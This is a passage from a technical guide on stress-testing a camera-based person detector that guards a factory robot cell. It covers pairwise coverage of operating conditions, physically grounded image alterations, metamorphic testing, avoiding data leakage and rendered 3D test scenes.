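| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Posture | upright, bending, crouching, lying |
| Clothing | work clothes, high-visibility vest, hooded overall, fire protection suit |
| Carried object | nothing, toolbox, box, long panel |
| Share of body hidden by fixed objects | none, under a third, one to two thirds, over two thirds |
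| Light level | 200, 400, 700, 1,000 lux |
| Glare | none, shiny floor, lamp in view, low sun |
| Lens | clean, dusty, oily, slightly out of focus |
| Others nearby | nobody, one person, one AGV, two AGVs |

Testing every combination of eight factors with four levels each would take 4⁸ = 65,536 tests. Combinatorial testing requires fewer tests. A test set has full *n*-wise coverage if, for every choice of *n* factors, each combination of their levels occurs in at least one test. When *n* = 2, the method is called pairwise testing.

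Eight factors with four levels each form 28 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 28 × 16 = 448 combinations to cover. Each test covers 28 of them, one for each pair of factors, so full pairwise coverage needs at least 448 / 28 = 16 tests. For triples, there are 56 × 64 = 3,584 combinations, which need at least 64 tests. Pairwise coverage of eight factors actually takes more than 16 tests, because with exactly 16 each combination could occur only once, which is possible for at most five four-level factors.

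### How a complete pairwise set can omit the dangerous case

Pairwise coverage does not guarantee a test that combines the crouching worker, the box and the glare. If a complete pairwise set happens to contain that test, the tester could replace it with the three tests below without changing the other five factors.

| Test | Posture | Carried object | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | crouching | box | low sun |
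| Replacement 1 | crouching | box | none |
| Replacement 2 | crouching | nothing | low sun |
| Replacement 3 | upright | box | low sun |

Every pair from the original test occurs in at least one replacement, so pairwise coverage is still 100 percent, but the set no longer includes the dangerous triple. Such omissions are common. A set of 25 tests must omit at least 39 of the 64 combinations of posture, carried object and glare.

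The tester can require stronger coverage where the factors are likely to interact. In this example, 64 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of values for any three of posture, clothing, carried object and glare, and for any two of all eight factors. The tester can also add known dangerous cases by hand and let software choose the rest.

The tester can use constraints to exclude impossible combinations. Constraints should rule out only what cannot happen, because the remaining set will look complete even if a realistic case has been wrongly removed. For example, a test set that excludes people lying on the floor while carrying a box could omit a worker who has fallen and is lying underneath one.

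NIST reports that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors, and suggests that testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can provide high assurance. Much of the research behind such limits concerns conventional software, in which certain input values can activate a faulty branch of the program. A vision model has no such branches, so the six-factor limit is unproven for it. NIST quotes some evidence from automated driving, a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which three-way testing found every type of fault, while random and search-based testing did not do so in all experiments.

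### What Bosch found in driving datasets

Work at Bosch in 2020 shows most clearly how many tests are needed in practice. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues modelled a child crossing the road in front of a car. Ten factors, including time of day, haze, street condition and the pedestrian's contrast with the background, gave 11,520 combinations. A constraint that wet or icy streets always reflect light reduced this to 9,216. They then used PICT, an open-source generator, to produce the following test sets.

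| Factors combined (*n*) | Combinations to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |

Three-way coverage takes few tests here, and even six-way coverage takes only about an eighth of the full 9,216. Filming a thousand staged scenes would still be a large project, so high values of *n* are more practical with synthetic images.

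The team already had eight scenarios, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5 percent. PICT covered the remaining pairs with 15 more scenarios. Random selection was less efficient. Sets of 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about three. Sets of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. Real recordings would probably do worse than random selection, because common conditions appear in them far more often than rare ones.

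Testers can add a factor later and still use their old tests. A larger model of roads and lanes had 15 factors and 1.8 × 10¹² combinations, but 420 tests covered all its pairs. The team then added road friction with four levels. They needed 63 new tests when the old ones all assumed normal friction, but usually none when the old ones had random friction values. A tester of the robot cell can also reduce the number of new tests needed later by varying and recording details that are not yet in the ODD, such as floor colour or the worker's height.

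Gladisch and colleagues also measured coverage in two public driving datasets. Neither had detailed records of the conditions, so the team used the presence or absence of labelled object classes, such as bicycles or tunnels, instead. The 2,307 training images they used from Cityscapes covered 89.8 percent of pairs, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9 percent. In the larger AEV dataset, 10,557 images covered 96.4 percent. Thousands of images do not guarantee variety, since 13 purpose-built tests could have covered every pair for Cityscapes.

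Some of the missing pairs do not matter, because they involve labels that have the same value in every image. The percentages also cover only objects in the scene, not glare or dirty lenses. Most importantly, Gladisch and colleagues measured only coverage and did not run a vision model to find out whether the extra combinations exposed more failures.

### Giving dangerous combinations more images

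Ordinary *n*-wise coverage counts a combination as covered after one image. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts demand more for important cases. They give each level a weight and, in the standard version, multiply the weights to get the minimum number of images for a combination. Coverage is then

Σ min(*N*(*c*), *W*(*c*)) / Σ *W*(*c*),

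where both sums run over all possible combinations *c* of *n* factors, *N*(*c*) is the number of images showing *c*, and *W*(*c*) is the minimum required. They call this projection coverage because it looks at the dataset along a few factors at a time and ignores the rest.

In an example with two levels each of posture and clothing, upright posture and work clothes have weight 1, crouching has weight 3, and the fire protection suit has weight 2.

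| Combination | Images required | Images present | Images counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, work clothes | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Upright, suit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Crouching, work clothes | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Crouching, suit | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Unweighted coverage is three combinations out of four, or 75 percent. Weighted coverage is 5/12, or 42 percent, because the surplus of upright workers no longer raises the figure and the missing suited worker lowers it substantially. The weights reflect how important the experts consider each condition, while how often each condition occurs is accounted for in the failure-rate estimate.

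Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a detector for cars ahead. They used six factors, such as weather, bends and the number of lanes, and required an image for each pair of values from different factors. One pair was impossible because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting from five existing images, their software repeatedly chose the combination that would add the most coverage and used a driving simulator to generate an image of it. Six new images completed the set, bringing the total to 11, compared with the 72 needed to cover all combinations.

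Weights do not ensure that the images differ. Six consecutive frames of one suited worker would meet the requirement above, so for the robot cell the requirement should count separate entries into the cell, with different workers and paths.

### What full coverage leaves open

Coverage is measured only against the listed conditions. If steam is not on the list, a test set can reach 100 percent coverage without a single image of steam. CV-HAZOP and a library of triggering conditions make such omissions less likely, but neither can prove that the list is complete.

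Tests can also miss variation within a level. "Crouching" includes both a worker facing the camera and one curled up with their back to it, and "low sun" includes a bright patch beside the worker or directly over them. Finer levels help but require more tests. With eight factors, going from four levels to eight raises the minimum from 16 tests to 64 for pairwise coverage and from 64 to 512 for three-way coverage.

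Testing a combination with only one image can also miss failures. If the model misses the worker in 10 percent of the situations that fit a combination, one randomly chosen test has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 29 independent tests of that combination, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

Random repetition takes many tests, so it is more efficient to focus on conditions where failures are most likely. In their 2017 paper, Zendel and colleagues recommend that test data increase a hazard step by step until the algorithm fails. For glare in the robot cell, the tester would keep the worker, pose and background fixed and enlarge the bright patch until the model no longer detects the worker. If this happens at a level of glare that the sun can produce in the hall, the tester has found a failure that a single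 image labelled "low sun" might not have shown.

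## Altering real images

The easiest way to fill a gap in the test set is to alter a real image. A recording of a worker crossing the robot cell already shows the right floor, lamps and camera angle, and often someone has marked the worker in it. Software can alter an image in about a second. The altered image is useful only if the cell's cameras could have recorded something like it and the tester knows what the model should report.

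### What each alteration imitates

An image can degrade as light passes through the air and the lens, at the sensor, or when the camera's software processes and compresses it. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts alterations by the stage that causes them and by their visible effect. The cause matters because different faults can look alike. Defocus, movement and smoothing software all soften an image, but defocus varies with distance, movement smears in one direction and smoothing is often uniform. A model that copes with a standard blur filter may therefore still miss a worker who is blurred by walking.

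| Alteration | Physical cause | What the software does | What sets the severity in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Too little or too much light | Scales brightness and clips bright areas | Light meter readings, exposure settings |
| Sensor noise | Random arrival of photons, electronics | Adds a random error to each pixel | Repeated frames of a still scene |
| Motion blur | Movement while the shutter is open | Averages pixels along a line | Speed, exposure time, millimetres per pixel |
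| Defocus | Lens focused at the wrong distance | Spreads each point into a disc | Aperture and focus distance |
| Dirt or water on the lens | Dirt blocks light, drops bend it | Overlays a mask or distorts patches | Photographs through a soiled lens cover |
| Dust in the air | Particles scatter light | Mixes each pixel with the dust's colour | Contrast of a distant test card |
| Compression | Encoder discards detail | Saves the image at lower quality | The camera's encoder settings |
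| Geometric change | A camera mount slips | Shifts or rotates the image and its labels | Tolerance of the mount |
| Pasted object | Something enters the view | Copies pixels from another image | Size and position of real objects |

Simple filters are often physically inaccurate. Image files store brightness on a curve, so halving the pixel values does not halve the light. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a test of person detectors for search-and-rescue drones, first undoes this curve, then reduces the light, adds noise and reapplies the curve. The noise is needed because photons arrive at random. With a quarter of the light, the noise from this randomness doubles relative to the signal, so an image that is only darkened has less noise than a real dark one.

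Most motion blur filters blur the whole frame, which imitates a shaking camera. The cell's cameras are fixed, so a walking worker blurs while the floor stays sharp. To imitate that, the tester needs the worker's outline and must blur only the area inside it. Dust and dirt can also disturb the cameras' depth readings. If the system uses those readings, altering only the colour image makes the test too easy.

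### Metamorphic testing

Changing the lighting or adding noise to an image does not move the worker, so the original label still holds. Most footage from a running cell has no labels, but metamorphic testing can still use it because the method compares two outputs of the same model. The tester specifies how the output for the altered image should relate to the output for the original. If the outputs violate that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

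Let *D*(*x*) be the set of people the model detects in image *x*, and *τ* the alteration. For dimmer light, the relation preserves the answer:

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) = *D*(*x*),

with some tolerance for small shifts of the rectangles. For a pasted worker, the answer changes predictably:

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) = *D*(*x*) ∪ {*b*},

where *b* is the rectangle around the new worker. Fixed cameras make this second test fairly easy. The tester can cut a worker out of one recording and paste them at the same spot in another, which keeps their size and perspective correct. Doing this for the same moment in all three cameras also keeps the views consistent. The worker must not cover anyone already there, and they still need a shadow.

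*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of relation to traffic light detectors. Adding snow or overexposure to an image should leave the output unchanged, while recolouring a red light green should change only the reported colour. The twelve alterations reduced the mean average precision of four detectors by 39.8 percent. Mean average precision can hide missed people, so in the cell it is better to compare the outputs for the original and altered images person by person.

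Duran, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems*, tested software that locates people's joints. They compared metamorphic testing with ordinary testing against hand-made labels on 835 film stills. Each method found failures that the other missed, and with a broad set of rules, metamorphic testing found more at all but the strictest error thresholds. For 697 of the stills, at least one alteration made the software find a person in only the original or only the altered image. That figure overstates the problem because the 122 rule settings included extreme ones, such as cutting the resolution to a tenth.

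If the model misses a worker in both the original and the altered image, its outputs match and the test passes despite the error. Where labels exist, testers should therefore require the model to detect every labelled person in the altered image, and use metamorphic relations only for unlabelled footage.

### Setting severity from the camera

Most alteration software offers severity levels from 1 to 5, which have no fixed physical meaning. Becker and colleagues compared two functions, both called "Gaussian Blur". At level 1, one visibly softened the image and the other left it practically unchanged. One warping function even distorted the image more at level 2 than at level 3. It also moved objects without moving their labels, so some apparent misses were labelling errors.

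The tester can avoid these levels by calculating the severity from the camera. For motion blur, the length in pixels is

*blur* = *v* × *t* / *s*,

where *v* is the person's speed, *t* the exposure time and *s* the width of the scene that one pixel covers at the person's distance. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 16 millimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. If each pixel covers 4 millimetres, the blur is 4 pixels long. Arms and legs, for which the cell's ODD allows 2 metres per second, smear over 5 pixels. At 9 metres from the same camera each pixel covers 9 millimetres, and the walking worker's blur shrinks to less than 2 pixels.

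A 20-pixel blur therefore tests a condition this camera does not meet, because the worker would have to move at 8 metres per second or the exposure would have to last 50 milliseconds. Many cameras lengthen the exposure automatically in dim light, so the tester should look up the longest exposure the settings allow and use that value for the darkest scenes.

The same approach works for other alterations:

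- **Exposure:** photographers measure light in stops, each of which halves it. Going from 1,000 to 200 lux, the range in the cell's ODD, costs log₂(5), or about 2.3 stops, if the camera settings stay fixed.
- **Defocus:** the blur disc is about *F* × *A* × |1/*z* − 1/*z*₀| pixels wide, where *F* is the focal length in pixels, *A* the width of the aperture, *z* the person's distance and *z*₀ the focus distance. With *F* = 1,000, a 2-millimetre aperture and focus at 6 metres, a worker at 4 metres is blurred by less than a fifth of a pixel. Visible defocus in this cell would mean that the lens had slipped.
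- **Dust:** each pixel becomes *J* × *T* + *A*ᵈ × (1 − *T*), where *J* is its original value, *A*ᵈ the colour of the dust and *T* the share of light that gets through. If evenly spread dust halves the contrast of a test card at 9 metres, *T* is 0.5 there and about 0.73 at 4 metres.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani's results show how much the choice of scale matters. They set blur length in proportion to frame size, so their strongest setting was 100 pixels in one dataset and 16 in another. Most people in both datasets were a similar size in pixels. Three detectors found almost nobody in the first dataset and between 33 and 48 percent of people in the second. The longer blur is enough to predict this difference, though it could easily be mistaken for an effect of flying height because the first dataset was filmed from higher up.

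Matching a single image statistic isn't enough either. The two researchers' strongest smoke and dust settings left images with nearly the same contrast, yet one detector found 39 percent of people in the smoke and 6 percent in the dust. They did not isolate the reason, which could be colour, graininess or uneven density. A tester should therefore copy the colour and texture of the plant's own dust as well as its thickness.

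### Finding the point of failure

Once the severity has a physical unit, the tester can plot misses against it. The detection threshold has to stay the same across all tests, because the real system will not adjust it for each kind of bad image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani fixed their threshold using clean images. The table gives the share of people their three detectors missed in 862 drone images at decreasing light levels.

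| Light lost | Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12% | 11% | 11% |
| 1.60 stops | 33% | 58% | 74% | 82% |
| 2.94 stops | 13% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| 4.47 stops | 4.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The detectors appear to perform about equally on the original images, but at 1.6 stops one misses far fewer people than the others. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of image classifiers can also change with severity in ways that an average hides. The steps in the table are also too coarse to show where the detectors fail, since most of the decline in performance occurs before or soon after the first step. In the cell, testing in half-stop steps up to 2.3 stops and a few steps beyond would show whether the model fails inside the ODD and how much margin it has outside it.

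For each recorded entry, the point of failure is the lowest severity at which the system no longer requests a stop in time. The tester can plot the share of entries missed at each severity and mark the limit of the ODD on the same axis. The system fails the stress test if it misses any entry below that limit. The plot should also include false alarms. Simulated sun glint on water raised one drone detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, and a similar increase in a factory would cause constant stops.

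A tester should run the whole range of severities in the ODD, because testing only the worst saves time but can miss failures. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four detectors and found that average accuracy fell steadily as most alterations became more severe. Results on individual images do not always follow that trend. Duran and colleagues found that, contrary to their expectation, strong motion blur did not expose every failure that weak blur did. A model may detect a worker at 5 pixels of blur but miss the same worker at 3.

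### Combining alterations

In a real hall, dim light, dust and movement occur together. The pairwise method used for the ODD can also combine alterations. An early example is *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), in which Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues used 19 road images to test three models that predict a steering angle. They used seven alterations, including blur, brightness and rotation, with ten settings each. For each image, they kept only the settings that changed no model's steering angle by more than 2.5 degrees when applied alone, then combined these in pairwise test sets.

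For one image, 29 of 121 combined tests produced inconsistent steering in one model and 95 in another. The filter had kept only settings that were harmless alone, so the failures came from the combinations. But this filter would be dangerous in a safety test because it treats a setting as invalid when a model fails on it. It would therefore remove a realistic blur that hides a worker. Validity should depend on the camera and the operational design domain (ODD), not on the model's output.

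Testing every combination soon requires a large number of runs. In *TestifAI*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of most combinations instead. Three alterations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 combinations. They ran the 91 that involve at most two alterations and used the results to predict the 125 that involve all three.

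If the alterations acted independently, a model's accuracy under several at once would be the product of its accuracies under each. A model that is right on 90, 80 and 70 percent of images under three separate alterations would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, under all three. The tests with two alterations show whether the effects are independent. Where they aren't, a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) learns the interactions from the same results.

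Across four image tasks and one language task, the error for groups of combinations was mostly below 7 percentage points, and the method needed 60 to 80 percent fewer model runs. For a YOLOv11 detector on 1,000 driving images, it cut the number of runs from 216,000 to about 58,000. The predictions were less accurate when all three alterations were at level 3 or above, where testers need them most, and the largest error there was about 11 points.

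With an error that large, testers cannot use the predictions to pass a safety function that must detect every entry in the stress test. The method also cannot predict a failure that appears only when three alterations are combined. Testers can still use it to decide which combinations to run first.

Alterations should follow the order in which the effects occur in a real image, starting with the scene and the air, then the lens, the sensor and compression. If noise is added before blur, for example, the blur smooths it away, whereas a real sensor adds noise after the lens has blurred the image. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that order made little difference to their steering models, but Becker and colleagues warn that it can change the image materially and recommend always reporting it.

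### Keeping training and test images apart

A test can be far too easy if the developer has already trained the model on the same alterations. When Lu and colleagues added their altered images to the training data, mean average precision on the altered test images rose by 67.5 percent. This is good evidence that the detectors learned to handle those twelve effects, but little evidence of how they would handle effects absent from the training data.

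Holding back a few alterations from training for use in testing helps only if they differ enough from the training alterations. *BIRD* (2025) describes training on 15 types of corruption and testing on four others. One of the four was Gaussian blur, while the training types included defocus and motion blur. A stricter test would also keep out of training every alteration that has the same cause or appearance as a test alteration. For the cell, the tester should ask the developer for a list of all training alterations and their settings, and then create the test alterations with different software or, better, use dust and dirt photographed on site.

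Copies of the same photograph cause a second kind of leak. If the original is in the training set and a darkened copy is in the test set, the model may detect the worker because it has learned that scene. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models memorise near-identical images as well as exact duplicates. Splitting images at random can easily cause this leak. An engineer quoted in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them this way, 70 percent for training and 30 for validation.

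In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, a random split left 75 percent of the test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. Grouping similar images and altered copies, then assigning each group to one side of the split, reduced this to zero. The grouping used a 64-bit fingerprint to detect similar images, but heavy blur or darkness may change such a fingerprint, so it is safer to record the source of every altered image.

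In the cell, the group should be a whole visit, with all its frames, all three camera views and every altered copy. Keeping each worker on one side of the split is stricter. Altered copies don't count as new entries towards the 3,000 in the pass criterion.

### Artificial noise and real change

Vinaykumar and Kamasani provide the most direct recent evidence on whether a person detector's robustness to a filter carries over to the real condition. They retrained their detectors on images darkened by 1.60 and 2.94 stops and tested them on images darkened by 4.47 stops. At that level, YOLOv11 had found nobody before retraining and found 19 percent of people afterward. The gain hardly carried over to 300 real night images, where it found 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before retraining. The night images showed lit city streets rather than open country, and there was no daytime comparison, so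 darkness may not explain all the misses.

Results from other vision tasks are mixed. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), image classifiers ranked differently on artificial corruptions than on natural changes, although two of the three training methods had only one run each on the artificial set. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) studied how to match corresponding points between images. The training method that did best on artificial distortions also did best on real ones, scoring 64.5 against 62.8 for the untreated model. But several popular augmentation methods scored below the untreated model on the real images, the worst at 57.5. Artificial tests can therefore help identify a better model, but a gain on them is weak evidence of a gain in the hall.

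Some real image changes are easy to produce by adjusting the camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced a dataset of 202,000 photographs taken under controlled light and camera settings, and found that existing digital augmentations did not cover the resulting changes. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the controlled part of the dataset combined three settings each for sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, giving 27 versions of every scene.

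A tester could do something similar in the cell with the arm parked. A worker walks the same path while the tester dims the lamps, lengthens the exposure and fits a soiled lens cover. If the model misses the worker at about the same severity in these recordings as in the altered images, the filters are probably good enough for those conditions. If it fails at a lower severity in the real recordings, the tester should correct the filters before relying on any apparent margin.

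## Rendering test scenes from 3D models

Rendering can show a scene from a new angle or change a worker's pose from standing to crouching, whereas filters can only change how an existing photograph looks. The tester models the site, the people and the cameras, places everything, renders the images and exports the labels.

A factory cell is easier to model than a public road. The robot cell has one floor plan, three fixed cameras, a known set of lamps and a limited range of work clothes, while testing a driving system requires many scenes with new streets, buildings and crowds.

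### Modelling the cell and its people

The tester starts with a measured floor plan or a laser scan, adds the manufacturers' design models of the arm and the AGVs, and gives each surface a material that determines its colour and how it reflects light. These models tend to look too clean. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of industrial parts on renders and noted that hand-built models lack the imperfections of real parts. They also reconstructed objects from photographs, which gave realistic surfaces but sometimes left errors in the shape that somebody had to fix.

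People take more work to model. A digital human is a surface stretched over a jointed skeleton. When the skeleton bends, simple software stretches the clothing like skin, whereas real fabric creases and hangs. A stiff fire protection suit on a crouching figure is therefore likely to look wrong unless the tester simulates the cloth or scans a colleague wearing the suit in that posture. For a movement such as tying a shoe, motion capture of a real person is more reliable than an animator's guess. If the figure carries a box, its hands must touch the box and its back must lean to balance the weight.

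Reflections and dust are also difficult to render. A worker's reflection in a polished cabinet will look right only if the tester has measured the cabinet's gloss and modelled everything it reflects, including parts of the hall outside the cameras' view. Evenly spread dust needs only the simple contrast formula used for altering photographs, but for a cloud drifting through a beam of light, the software must calculate how light scatters inside the cloud, which takes much longer. Where the rendered dust doesn't look like the plant's own, real recordings are the better choice.

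### Modelling the cameras

Rendering software often defaults to an ideal pinhole camera, which has no blur, noise or lens distortion. The tester replaces it with a model of each real camera, built from that camera's measured position, direction, focal length and distortion.

In *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, a dissertation on rendered street scenes, Hagn (2024) first added lens blur and colour fringes, then sensor noise, and finally set the exposure and applied the brightness curve of a finished photograph. The renders stored a wide range of light values, so detail in very bright areas remained when the exposure was set. Automatic exposure depends on the whole picture, so a bright lamp in view can darken the worker beside it.

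Hagn adjusted the strength of each effect until a model trained on renders and a model trained on real street photographs performed as similarly as possible on real street photographs. The overlap between predicted and true image regions rose from 40.4 to 47.6 percent. This was a training experiment, but it shows that the camera model alone can noticeably change a vision model's behaviour.

Leaving out noise does not always make a test easier. When Hagn added increasing noise to the input, two of three models improved slightly before they got worse, probably because their training images also contained a little noise. The tester should therefore match the real sensor. A common model for the noise in a pixel is

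variance = *g* × *S* + *r*²,

where *S* is the amount of light recorded, *g* describes the randomness of arriving light and *r* the noise of the electronics. Repeated frames of a still scene give both constants. Hagn used the same variance at every brightness, which is simpler but tends to make dark areas too noisy or bright areas too clean.

Mounting errors need separate renders. Araya-Martinez and colleagues used randomly placed cameras that always pointed straight at a reference point, so their images covered many viewpoints but no crooked mounts. In the robot cell, a crooked mount matters more than a range of viewpoints. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels rotates by one degree, the image shifts by about 17 pixels. Software that still uses the old calibration then misplaces a person 9 metres away by about 16 centimetres, the distance a worker walks in a tenth of a second.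 To test for this error, the tester rotates the virtual camera to the limit of the mount's tolerance and leaves the software's calibration unchanged.

The cell's cameras also record depth. A renderer calculates every distance exactly, but real depth cameras often lose readings on shiny or dark surfaces and at the edges of objects. The tester has to remove or distort the rendered readings in the same places, or the test data will be cleaner than what the real cameras record.

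### Placing objects, rendering and exporting labels

A script can place workers, boxes and vehicles at fixed positions, or at random within rules that keep feet on the floor and stop objects from passing through each other. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes Replicator, a current tool that lets users script scenes and generates labels for the objects in them.

Overly narrow placement rules can hide errors. In one batch of SynPeDS, a rendered dataset from a German research project on safe automated driving, most pedestrians stood in two narrow strips along the pavements. A model trained on that batch labelled the road under a pedestrian's feet as pavement. Hagn attributes this to the lack of training examples with people on the road. A test set with the same placement rule would not have revealed the mistake.

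The tester should save the random seed, the number from which the software derives all its random choices. With a fixed seed, the software of Araya-Martinez and colleagues can reproduce a single frame exactly as it appeared in the full sequence. Without the saved seed, a tester may be unable to recreate a failure.

Physically based renderers trace light as it bounces around the scene, while game engines use approximations to render faster. In a 2020 experiment by Syed Sha, Grau and Hagn, which the dissertation reprints, one physically based frame took about six minutes on a server. At that speed, a five-second entry into the robot cell, filmed by three cameras at ten frames per second, would take 15 hours to render. It therefore makes sense to look for weaknesses in single frames and render complete entries only when the tester needs to know whether the arm would stop in time.

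Labels take little time to generate, at one or two seconds per frame in the same experiment. The renderer tracks which object produced each pixel, so it can export exact boxes, distances and postures, even for people an annotator might overlook. Someone still has to decide whether a box should enclose the whole body or only the visible part. Hagn reports that the three companies that rendered SynPeDS implemented some labels differently.

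No detector could find a worker hidden from all three cameras, so missing them should not lower the vision model's score on those images. But the arm can still hit them, so the tester must keep them in the record of the entry and count a missed entry if the system does not stop in time.

### Changing one factor at a time

In a one-factor sweep, the tester changes a single property of the scene in steps and keeps everything else the same, so any change in the model's output comes from that property.

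Syed Sha and colleagues rendered a pedestrian in dark clothes twice, changing only the fabric from shiny to matt, a difference few testers would have listed as a hazard. A model trained on real street photographs correctly labelled 98 percent of the pedestrian's pixels in the shiny version and 57 percent in the matt one.

The same change had little effect in other settings. The model lost less than three percentage points when the sun was in a different position, and almost nothing when the pedestrian wore bright clothes. A sweep establishes a cause only for the scene in which the tester ran it, so it is worth repeating with other clothes, light and postures. This still takes far fewer renders than testing every combination. Eight factors with ten steps each need at most 80 renders per starting scene, compared with 100 million for the full grid.

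### Worked example: the arm hides a worker

Suppose a worker in ordinary clothes stands upright 6 metres from one camera, under 700 lux. The tester wants to know how much of the worker the robot arm can hide before the model misses them. The share hidden is

*o* = 1 − *V* / *V*₀,

where *V* is the number of the worker's pixels visible with the arm in place and *V*₀ the number visible with the arm removed. A script moves the arm until it hides 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent, and renders an image at each step. Pose, light and distance stay fixed.

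The arm also casts a shadow, which would change the light on the worker. The tester turns off the arm's shadow and reflections for the main sweep, then repeats the sweep with both on. Any difference between the two results comes from the light, because the arm hides the same pixels in both sweeps.

The scores below are invented. The model reports a person if the score is at least 0.50.

| Share hidden | Score when the arm covers the legs first | Score when the arm covers the head first |
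|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Both curves start high, so the model easily detects this worker in full view. A low score at 0 percent would have pointed to the clothing, pose or light. When the head is covered first, the model starts to miss the worker with between 30 and 40 percent of the body hidden, and a few more renders in one-percent steps would locate the limit. When the legs are covered first, it detects the worker until more than 70 percent is hidden. Detection of this worker therefore depends on which part of the body is hidden as well as how much.

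The legs-first column dips at 30 percent, but the model detects the worker again at 40 percent, so the amount hidden cannot explain the dip. Perhaps the edge of the arm lines up with the worker's belt and the two merge into one shape. A tester who rendered only 0, 50 and 90 percent would have missed the dip.

The tester next renders the same moments from the other two cameras and applies the system's rule for combining views. If the system would still miss the worker, the tester renders a full sequence with both the arm and the worker moving to check whether the miss lasts long enough to prevent a stop.

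Syed Sha and colleagues also studied occlusion, but their 29,700 frames varied position, orientation and sunlight as well. On average, one model's performance held steady until about 35 percent of the pedestrian was hidden, and another's until about 15 percent. Individual frames differed widely from these averages, so 35 percent is not a safe limit for any particular scene.

### Varying everything at once

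Domain randomisation varies many properties of the scene at once. Developers use it to train models, on the theory that a model exposed to enough artificial variety will treat real images as one more variation. The training images may be implausible, with a purple factory floor, for example, but a test image with a purple floor is valid only if the plant could have one.

Araya-Martinez and colleagues used guided domain randomisation, which restricts light, materials and placement to physically plausible values. They trained on sets of 4,000 renders and tested on 508 real images of 32 kinds of industrial parts. Their best mean average precision was 95.1 percent. How they varied the images seemed to matter more than the number of images. For a test, the ranges of light, materials and placement should come from the ODD.

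Random scenes are useful for finding combinations that nobody thought to list. But they make failures hard to explain, because a scene the model fails on differs in many ways from one it handles. The share of failures also depends on the ranges from which scene settings are drawn, so it does not estimate the failure rate in operation. Renders that reuse the same few digital people are not independent tests, even if there are thousands of them.

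*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) proposes generating training data by starting from a specific hazard, such as a blocked sensor. The software builds a scene for that hazard and then varies the light, viewpoint, posture, sensor noise and objects blocking the view. A tester could create test scenes the same way for each hazard on a CV-HAZOP list.

Hagn's validation system, VALERIE, generates random street scenes and runs the vision model on them. If the model misses someone, the system can render the scene again with different settings. For example, if the model misses a child at sunset, a second render in daylight shows whether the light caused the miss. One VALERIE set contains 10,855 images of 700 scenes, many of them repeated in different light. Hagn considers such repeats important for validation but warns that training on the whole set would bias a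 model.

### Rendered people whom real-trained detectors miss

Hagn tested two pedestrian detectors on VALERIE images. The detectors' developers had trained them on real street photographs from the CityPersons and EuroCity Persons collections. A factory tester is usually in a similar position, with a finished model and the aim of finding its weaknesses with renders.

Some misses are unsurprising because the person is tiny or mostly hidden. To exclude these, Hagn trained a separate classifier to predict whether a detector should be able to find a person, based on the person's size, distance, position and contrast, and how much of them is visible. If the detector missed someone the classifier rated as detectable, Hagn took this as strong evidence that the detector's training data lacked similar people.

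The method found 23 such gaps in the CityPersons detector and 15 in the EuroCity Persons detector. Both often missed a man in traditional Arab clothing. They were also more likely to miss sitting and kneeling people, especially a sitting child, and two standing women with unusual gestures. The kneeling figures are the most relevant to the robot cell, where a worker tying a shoe had already caused trouble.

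Another possible explanation for these misses is that a digital person looks less natural kneeling than standing. The tester can check this in the robot cell by parking the arm and photographing real colleagues in the same posture.

### Three industrial studies

Three industrial teams mostly trained models on synthetic data and tested them on real data, so their results provide more evidence about how useful synthetic data is for training than for testing.

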